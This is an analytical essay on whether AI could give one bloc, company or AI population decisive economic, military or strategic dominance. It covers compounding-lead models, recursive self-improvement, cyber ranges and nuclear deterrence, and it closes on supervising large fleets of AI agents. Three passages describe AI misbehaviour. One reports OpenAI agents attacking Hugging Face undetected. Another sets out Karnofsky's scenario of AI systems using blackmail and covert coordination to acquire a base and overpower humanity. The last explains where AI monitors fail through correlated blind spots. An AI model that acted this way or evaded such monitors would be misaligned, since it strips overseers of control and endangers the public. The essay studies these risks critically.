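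The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how capable their AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap is the difference in chips, data centres and power. A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories, matters when investment is slow to respond. Together these determine the gap in income. The leader starts with a temporary advantage lasting between three months and two years. Once that has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations describe what happens each year:

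*change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − d₁ × technology gap*

*change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − d₂ × deployment gap*

The number *β* measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and *ρ* measures how much better AI encourages wider use. These two effects widen the gaps. The decay rates *d₁* and *d₂* measure how quickly copying and catching up would close the gaps if nothing else were happening. The lead grows without limit when

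*β × ρ > d₁ × d₂*

Sytsma's example of this "flywheel" sets *β* and *ρ* to 0.9 and both decay rates to 0.2. The reinforcing effects multiply to 0.81 and the decay rates to 0.04. Suppose both gaps start at 1, which on this logarithmic scale means that the leader is ahead by a factor of about 2.7. Each gap shrinks by 0.2 a year through copying and grows by 0.9 through the other gap, so both start widening at a rate of 0.7 a year. If *β* and *ρ* were 0.1 instead, the same gaps would start shrinking at a rate of 0.1 a year. The lead can therefore keep growing even if the follower eventually copies everything, as long as the leader learns faster than the follower copies.

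Scarce hardware stops the flywheel, because the leader can't deploy AI it has no chips to run. But scarcity opens a slower route in which the leader spends its higher income on more hardware, runs more AI, learns from the experience and earns still more. In another of Sytsma's examples, *β* is 0.2, *ρ* is 0.4 and all the decay rates are 0.15. The flywheel would turn if hardware were plentiful, since 0.08 is more than 0.0225. A shortage can hold the leader back or shut its rivals out, depending on how much of its extra income the leader reinvests. The lead fades at a reinvestment rate of 0.05, which corresponds very roughly to spending 5% of national output a year on AI infrastructure. By the model's formula, the lead would grow at 0.07.

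The third route is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. In the model, the technology gap then widens by itself, because the leader's better AI is also better at AI research. Copying is too weak to close the gap, and *d₁* is in effect negative.

### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about 20 to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62% of runs. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades to reach that gap. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing slowly, and the leader was on average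 only about 30% richer at the end.

With fast investment, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%, but the blocs converged in about a fifth of runs either way. The strength of the feedback determined whether the lead would last, and the head start mainly affected how large the lead had grown by year 20.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma attributes the gap in 80 of the other 82 runs to reinvestment in hardware, and in the remaining two to the flywheel, which tends to run out of chips as deployment grows.

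These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The most important range, for the technology gap's effect on itself, runs from −0.30 (fast copying) to 0.50 (a strong intelligence explosion). Sytsma treated every value in that range as equally likely, so about five-eighths of the draws assumed an explosion from the start. The bottom of the range comes from evidence on how quickly research loses its value. The top comes from a forecast of how much automation would speed up AI research, and assumes that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader.

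The results can be separated from that choice by splitting the runs according to whether they had an intelligence explosion. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had one, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without one, only about 5% did. Someone who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at one in ten would therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of runs, rather than the 51% that Sytsma's ranges give overall. The model is more useful for showing how much the chance of dominance depends on an intelligence explosion than for estimating that chance.

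### Acting late

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap after the leader had become five times as rich. In one set of tests, the follower adopted "full-stack denial", which combines tight controls on advanced chips with other measures to slow the leader's research and hardware growth. In the other, it adopted "ecosystem containment", which uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar restrictions to keep the leader's AI out of third countries. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented by year 20.

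| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The right-hand column covers only about 80 runs, but the difference is too large to be sampling error. Without an explosion, the leader's advantage depends on income, hardware and deployment, all of which denial can reduce, but with an explosion the technology gap keeps widening despite denial. In explosion cases, even strong denial prevented only about a quarter of hundredfold gaps when the follower acted early. Where it failed to prevent the gap, it delayed it by only 1.3 years on average.

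Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. But it is hard to tell whether a small lead is about to fade or compound. A government may act too late if it waits for proof, or start an economic war over a lead that would have disappeared anyway if it acts at once. Sytsma suggests watching how fast AI use is spreading, how much of the proceeds is reinvested in hardware, and how much companies learn from their customers' use. These show the strength of the feedback that makes a lead compound more directly than a model's test scores do.

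A follower can cut off a leader's supplies only if it controls something the leader needs. A coalition that included the Netherlands and Taiwan might be able to stop a leader's chip supply. A poorer country without that leverage could change very little, even if it made the right decisions in time.

Several simplifications make the model's results more extreme. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that the rates of copying and learning never change. But copying plausibly gets easier as the gap grows, because a country that is further behind has more to copy. In that case, many of the runaway leads would level off at a large but finite gap. The model also leaves out alliances and most of the ways governments respond to one another.

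The model also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI capable of fully building its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of it. The runs in which the leader gets furthest ahead mostly involve an intelligence explosion, so the AI's obedience is also most doubtful in those runs. A country that wins the economic race in this model could therefore lose control of its AI workforce.

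### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. Automating AI research would not guarantee this, because progress can slow even in a fully automated laboratory if each improvement is harder to find than the last. That possibility counts against the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

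Their estimate multiplies three numbers:

- The first compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability, with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- The second is how much AI research productivity rises when models improve by one point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. From what engineers report about their own work, Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 9% since coding agents appeared.
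- The third is how many points the index rises when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which is around 6.5.

Progress sustains itself if the product of the three factors is more than 1. At present it is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. The second factor would have to rise from 9% to about 15% to bring the product to 1, if the other two stayed the same.

This is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate in which algorithmic efficiency across the whole of AI training grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the current 9% would already exceed. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort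 may be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. If effort grew ninefold a year, the threshold would be about 31%.

Two of the economists involved, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration, and that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming. The paper also finds that the second number has been rising.

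Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But spending does not measure what the agents produce. In a METR test reported by The Decoder, six models tried to speed up an already highly optimised training program and made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) discusses the common view that agents are so far making the easy improvements in research. If that view is right, later gains may be smaller than present ones, since the easy improvements will run out.

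### Bottlenecks

Shortages of things other than intelligence could slow research. AI agents still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its released models. Research could also slow for lack of good data, or of human judgement about which ideas to pursue. A chip shortage would slow the whole field, but it wouldn't necessarily help followers catch up, because the company with the most chips could still run the most experiments.

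AI may also speed up some parts of the work and leave others untouched. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and an observer halfway through one could easily mistake it for an explosion. Suppose that training a model takes two steps with equal computing costs, and that AI can improve only the second. Making the second step ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by about 80%. A second tenfold improvement adds only another 9%, because the first step now accounts for almost all the cost.

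Even a temporary spurt can lead to a lasting advantage. In RAND's model, a head start of a few months is enough to start a lead that keeps growing if the other feedback is strong. In Davidson's scenario, a company uses its months of advantage to buy chips and build factories. Without such feedback, rivals would catch up after the spurt ended, as they usually have in the past.

AI might also become extremely good at AI research without becoming equally good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which improve AI itself, from "broad" abilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Narrow abilities may advance faster because their results are easier to check. An explosion in narrow abilities need not make the economy grow faster, so it would not by itself produce the accelerating growth in Davidson's equation.

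Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a stronger claim. He disputes the common inference that automating AI research will soon produce AI that surpasses people at everything. He argues that a system learns to solve real problems only by meeting them, which takes slow and expensive work outside the data centre. Reed welcomes this because it gives society time to adapt, but the slower pace would not necessarily protect followers. If AI learns mainly from use, the company with the most customers learns the most. This learning effect drives RAND's flywheel. Still, such a lead would grow more slowly than one from an intelligence explosion, and RAND's tests suggest that a follower would have a much better chance of stopping it.

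An intelligence explosion would not have to favour one owner, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a model of AI self-improvement to several research groups and finds that sharing improvements can make progress self-amplifying across the field, even when no single group could achieve this alone. If companies depend on each other's discoveries in this way, one that stopped sharing might cut itself off from the source of the acceleration. Dominance depends on how much of the improvement stays with the leader. If ideas and models spread quickly enough, the gap between companies could narrow even while progress was explosive.

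### Slow adoption

Economic statistics do not yet show anything like the growth Davidson describes. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. By comparison, an economy that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year.

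There are good reasons for the adoption of AI to lag behind its abilities, even if executives are poor forecasters and output figures miss some of the benefits, such as the value people get from a free chatbot. A bank that wants AI to approve loans has to change its software, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator, and it may wait until another bank has tried it. Law or habit can keep people in a job for years after a machine could do it. If adoption is slow everywhere, a country with the best AI may not grow much faster than the others, and the others will have more time to copy it.

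AI companies can put agents to work in their own laboratories immediately and reinvest their revenue in chips without any visible change in national output. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this feedback loop within AI companies is already operating, and cite an estimate that the companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. A company could therefore gain a long lead over its competitors while the wider economy looked almost normal.

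However, the loop does not yet pay for itself. Outside investors still provide most of the money that AI companies spend, because they expect large profits later. If adoption stays slow and those profits don't arrive, investors could stop a leading company's expansion before any rival or government does.

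## Could AI labour give one side a decisive military advantage?

A country whose economy outgrew its rivals' could buy a bigger army, but AI labour could also strengthen an army directly. The agents that write software and analyse data for companies could break into enemy networks, design missiles and search satellite pictures. How much they would add depends on how much of each job a computer can do. A network attack happens almost entirely on computers, while building an armed drone also takes a motor, a battery, explosives and a factory.

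### Cyberattacks

An attacker with many copies of a capable model could try to break into thousands of networks at once. In spring 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The model succeeded 73% of the time.

Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack requires many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built a "cyber range", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May a newer version captured it in 6 of 10. It also completed a second range, which no model had finished before,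 in 3 of 10, as ARY News reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts is a small sample, so 6 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths.

An attacker who can make many attempts doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt had a 30% chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 97% of the time. On a defended network, the attempts would not be independent, because the first failure might alert the defenders, who could then fix the flaw before later copies tried to exploit it. AISI's ranges had no active defenders or security monitoring, so these success rates don't account for the main reason repeated attempts would fail. Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

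Defenders can run agents too. At present an attacker needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, and the defender has to protect all of them. A RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI could reverse this advantage by removing flaws before anyone installs the software, according to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. But an attacker who gains control of the AI that monitors a network may gain control of the network too. The change would also take time, because armies and power companies keep old software for decades. A side that had much better attack agents a year before its rivals could do a lot of damage in that year.

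### Designing weapons

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten. His evidence includes the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development, and another 21 to 22% on sales, finance, law and administration. Nearly all of that is for office work, apart from some test equipment and fuel. The remaining 31 to 51% pays for building and launching the rockets.

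These accounts do not by themselves support a factor of ten. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still pay for production, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Reaching ten would require production costs to fall by 70 to 80% as well. Pimpale argues that much of this saving is possible, because production also involves desk work by engineers and because research often makes up most of a component's price. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. He expects even larger savings on military equipment, since security clearances and paperwork make it more expensive. However, the research cost of a weapon made by the thousand is already spread over many units, so AI would save a smaller share of its price.

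New weapons also need testing. Engineers can fly a small drone, crash it and rebuild it within days, so faster design would help a lot. A missile or a submarine takes far longer to build and test, and a fault may appear only after months of use. AI labour should therefore most speed up the development of small, cheap weapons, which are also the easiest for a poorer enemy to copy.

### Intelligence and planning

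The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted messages than its human analysts can review. AI agents could go through all of it. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, expect agents to play a growing part in intelligence, planning and logistics, but they found that many real-world uses were still experimental and that the agents were not very effective.

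An enemy who knows it is being watched can fool even very good analysts. The RAND team describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception. Such a system would move troops while no satellite was overhead, generate false radio traffic and direct large numbers of decoys. As ScienceBlog explains, the team also points out that combining reports from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. But computers often find good enough answers to NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, so the lack of information is a more serious limit. Analysis cannot recover what the sensors never recorded, and an enemy with cheap decoys can ensure that much of what they did record is false.

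A commander with a million AI staff officers could compare far more plans, but units at the front would still know things that headquarters didn't. The RAND team therefore expects armies to keep letting local units decide how to carry out their orders.

### Building weapons in large numbers

AI could also increase the number of weapons a military can use. Pilots take years to train, and an aircraft that carries one needs a cockpit, life support and an ejection seat. If AI flies the aircraft instead, an air force can build cheaper ones, store them for years like missiles and risk losing them.

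The RAND team uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, to show the value of numbers. Under this law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Suppose 300 advanced jets, each nine times as effective as a cheap drone, fight 950 drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

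They could also be the cheaper force. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 of the jets. But the law assumes that every aircraft can reach and fire at every enemy. Cheap drones often lack the range to cross an ocean, and an enemy could destroy them on the ground.

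Mass production does not obviously favour the side with the most AI workers. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College reports that Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's. He infers that the United States could make hundreds of millions. Ukraine's output also means that a much poorer country can make enough cheap weapons to be very hard to conquer. A country with more factories might beat one with better AI, at least until the AI had helped to build more factories. Davidson estimates that factories and robots might double every year soon after AGI arrives. At that rate, a country with a tenth of its enemy's production would need more than three years to catch up, even if the enemy's production stood still.

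Lacey expects AI alone to run the opening battles of a future war. But he thinks the losing side may refuse to give up, or both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either has won. In either case, human soldiers would still have to take and hold ground.

### Could AI systems defeat humanity by numbers alone?

Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that several hundred million AI systems with only human-level ability could overpower humanity if they coordinated against it. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one. They could earn money to rent more chips, and do research to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions of them. Li's estimate for the chips shipped through 2027 suggests that such numbers are plausible, though the agents running on those chips would belong to many owners and could not yet do everything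 a skilled person can.

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make an AI revolt harder. In his scenario, the AI systems therefore need an "AI headquarters", a site where they can run servers and build robots and weapons without interference. They might use persuasion, payment or blackmail to get people to buy the site, so that humans owned it on paper. If they already operated a country's drones, they might defend territory or make a deal with a government. Once the site had enough weapons and human allies, other countries might hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

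Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AI systems could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground. This would be difficult with 2026 hardware. At 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, 100 million agents would need about 1.7 million chips, plus electricity, cooling and spare parts. More efficient software could greatly reduce the number of chips. The AI systems could instead stay in ordinary data centres and hide their activity, but they would then depend on the people who run the buildings.

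Another reply is that many companies and governments would have AI, so no one system could overpower the rest. Karnofsky answers that this balance would not protect humans if the AI systems on every side joined forces against them, but that is a large assumption. Although copies of one model might well behave alike, models from rival companies would have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out, all without their supervisors noticing. If even a large minority of the systems kept obeying their owners, humans would still have AI workers to use against the rest.

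Karnofsky also expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the AI systems to a population that revolts only when it sees a chance of winning.

The argument is weakest where it moves from numbers to physical force, because hundreds of millions of remote workers do not have an army. That step is much more plausible if people have already connected AI systems to factories, robots and weapons, which Karnofsky thinks they will do because it is profitable. The danger he describes therefore depends heavily on how much physical equipment people let AI systems run and whether people can still take back control of it.

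### Nuclear weapons as a limit

A country with better agents, cheaper missiles and more drones than anyone else would still have good reason not to invade a nuclear-armed rival, provided the rival could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy some of the attacker's cities in return. This ability is called a second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this case in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Luisa Rodriguez interviewed them about it soon afterwards, in November 2025, for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity.

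Winter-Levy explained that between nuclear powers, the side that cares more and will run more risk tends to win a dispute, even if it is much poorer. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but still have little power to coerce it. By this reasoning, an economic lead like those in RAND's model would not let the leading country give orders to a nuclear-armed rival.

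James Fearon reaches the same conclusion for armies in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that a state without AGI is dangerous to invade if it can destroy some of its attacker's cities, even for an attacker with swarms of AI-controlled drones.

Nuclear deterrence leaves much of the world unprotected. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those without a nuclear-armed ally would have to rely on conventional defences. Nuclear weapons also don't help citizens against their own government. And they might not deter a population of AI systems like the one Karnofsky describes, which would have no cities of its own and might not care if ours were destroyed.

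### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons, stop the order to launch them, or intercept them in flight. Destroying them is hard because the attacker has to destroy every one. If the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance *p* of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them is *p*¹⁰⁰.

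| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even in the last row, the attacker has about a one-in-ten chance of suffering retaliation. To reduce that to one in a hundred, it would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each launcher, and it would have to know that it could achieve this. An attack that would probably fail at 99% per launcher would probably succeed at 99.9%, but measuring such small failure rates takes thousands of realistic tests. Nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force.

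This calculation assumes that the launchers fail independently, but they may all rely on the same command network for orders. A shared weakness like this can help the attacker far more than a large improvement in accuracy. Suppose the attacker destroys each launcher with 95% probability and also has a 50% chance of cutting the command links, so that no surviving launcher receives an order. Its chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.6% to about 50%.

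Nuclear states try not to depend on any single link. Lalwani said that the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, and that some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

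Shared failures can also hurt an attacker who relies on copies of one model to find all the targets. Suppose the attacker would otherwise have a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher and a 90% chance of destroying them all. If there is a 10% chance that the enemy has a decoy that fools every copy and saves at least one launcher, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 81%.

### Could AI find the weapons or stop them in flight?

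Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI might give one side a decisive military advantage. They imagine AI making the ocean "transparent", exposing submarines, and locating every mobile missile launcher. They also imagine a missile shield that would leave an enemy unable to strike back. The result could be a "strategic monopoly" in which one state dominates all the others.

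Winter-Levy and Lalwani found most of these possibilities unlikely. Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, seawater distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but it would need enormous numbers of sensors, some in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

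Land-based launchers are more exposed, because AI is good at finding familiar objects in large collections of images. It could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

Missile defence has to track hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and destroy them within about 30 minutes. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into an enemy's cities in the same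 way and hide them there.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani were least sure about cyberattacks on command systems. These systems almost certainly have flaws, and AI is getting better at finding them. But an attacker would need lasting, undetected access to some of the world's best-protected networks and could not test its software on the real target. Winter-Levy thought such an attack might delay retaliation rather than prevent it. A delay could still matter if it gave the attacker time to hunt down the remaining launchers.

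Pimpale is much less confident that deterrence will survive. He argues that disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive, and that cheap research by AI could make them affordable. He imagines large constellations of radar and laser satellites that spot submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Very accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might cut the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That could weaken the moral horror that has helped prevent such attacks.

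Pimpale's case depends on what it costs each side to counter the other's weapons. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender has to outspend the attacker. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defender would spend less. But that would be a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The enemy could still add decoys that cost less than either. The defender may also be able to use AI to make its own missiles cheaper, even if its AI is not as good.

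Pimpale's scenario is more worrying if an attacker would settle for less than complete success. Winter-Levy described a long dispute over whether partial success is worth much. Most academics hold that retaliation by even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be so devastating that destroying the rest would achieve little. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The five survivors in the first row of the table are enough to deter an attack on the academic view, but a leader who believed in damage limitation might risk attacking in a desperate crisis.

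### Temporary windows

Much of the case for deterrence assumes that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy compared how fast a state turns AI progress into military advantage with how fast its rivals adapt. If AI improved from below human level to far above it within months, a rival that could have protected itself with a few years' notice might be vulnerable for a while. Something similar happened on a small scale in the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

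A rival would see thousands of new satellites and sensors well before they were finished, but it might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing data it already had. Of the changes Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed, better analysis is the one AI labour could bring about most quickly and with the least new equipment.

Even then, somebody would have to decide to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, trusting that an AI system had found all of the enemy's. Lalwani doubted that a president would do so. Winter-Levy noted that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because American leaders thought the public would not accept an attack.

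Fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if no such strike is possible. In the same RAND collection as Fearon, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, and Miles Brundage warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent. For these reasons, another RAND report, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), advises the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race. It recommends making US systems more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons.

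The measures that protect a nuclear force also create risks. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing its command links may let junior officers launch without an order from the top. That makes its deterrent harder to disable, but it also makes it easier for someone to start a nuclear war by mistake.

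## Can a company supervise thousands of AI agents?

A general who relied on AI systems to find every enemy submarine would be trusting more analysis than any human staff could check. AI companies already have a smaller version of this problem. Their agents write code and run experiments at all hours, and a limited number of employees have to check that the work is sound and that no agent has done anything it wasn't asked to do. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realise until a week after the attack ended.

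### Why numbers make supervision harder

If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as a person would need to do it, one full-time supervisor can check ten agents that work at human speed for 40 hours a week. But agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so checking 10,000 of them would take about 4,200 full-time supervisors. Hiring those people would take far longer than starting the agents. By November, agents at OpenAI were doing 5.7 days of work per researcher each day. A researcher who checked all of it would have to check it almost six times as fast as a person could have done it, and would have no time left for anything else.

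Large employers have never checked everything their staff do. A bank relies on managers who know their own teams, audits of a small sample of transactions, and colleagues who notice when something looks wrong. These methods work best when clerks' mistakes are largely independent. Copies of one AI model share their faults, which makes a frequent fault easier to find, because a supervisor who reads 20 transcripts will probably see it. A fault that appears only in unusual circumstances is more dangerous, because audits may miss it until those circumstances arise, and then hundreds of copies may go wrong at the same time.

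### What happened to human review at one company

Programmers have long checked each other's work. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product. Each request and comment leaves a record, so researchers can measure how this checking changes when AI increases the amount of work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The researchers attributed a 1.46-fold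 rise to it when they compared developers only with others at the company in the same months.

The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
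| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many without comment. People did about as much careful reviewing as before, although the total number of pull requests had tripled. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold.

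The software did not become visibly worse, and developers later had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes than before. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was a formality, or the AI reviewers caught ordinary bugs about as well as people had. But this measure would miss a security flaw that nobody has found yet, and it does not show how many employees still understand the code. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also studied just one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its engineers' spending on it.

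Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. Some maintainers may have read changes without commenting, so these figures could understate human checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from people who run fleets of agents. Only about 50% of the fleet operators' pull requests were reviewed this way in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents explain at most part of the gap.

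AI-written code does not seem to be easier to check than other code. If it were, checking it less might be reasonable. In He and colleagues' study, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects approved AI-assisted changes fastest, and with the least scrutiny, when the changes came from contributors with little responsibility for the code. One would expect projects to check those contributors' work most carefully.

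### Handing the checking to other AI systems

A company would hand most of the checking to AI because employees auditing actions at random would catch few of the harmful ones. Suppose its agents take 3 million actions a day, such as running a command or sending a message, and one in 100,000 is harmful. That makes 30 harmful actions a day. If employees audited a random 1% of all actions, they would read 30,000 a day and find a harmful one about every three days.

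Now suppose an AI monitor reads everything, catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it misses one or two harmful actions and raises about 3,000 false alarms. About one alarm in a hundred is real, so an employee who reads alarms finds harmful actions nearly a thousand times as often as one who reads at random. But at ten minutes per alarm, the company would still need more than 60 people on duty every day, and many of them would be inclined to dismiss real alarms because almost all the others are false.

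A second monitor could check the first one's alarms. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, people would see only about three false alarms a day along with 27 real ones. Together, the monitors would miss about three harmful actions a day instead of one or two, which many companies would accept. But if the second monitor is a copy of the first, an innocent action that looks harmful to one will probably look harmful to the other, so the second will remove few false alarms. A monitor built from the same model as the agents may also share their blind spots.

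Monitors should be more likely to catch a long attack than a single harmful step. If an attack takes ten harmful actions and the monitor has an independent 95% chance of catching each, it will almost certainly catch at least one, but someone still has to understand the alarm and stop the agents.

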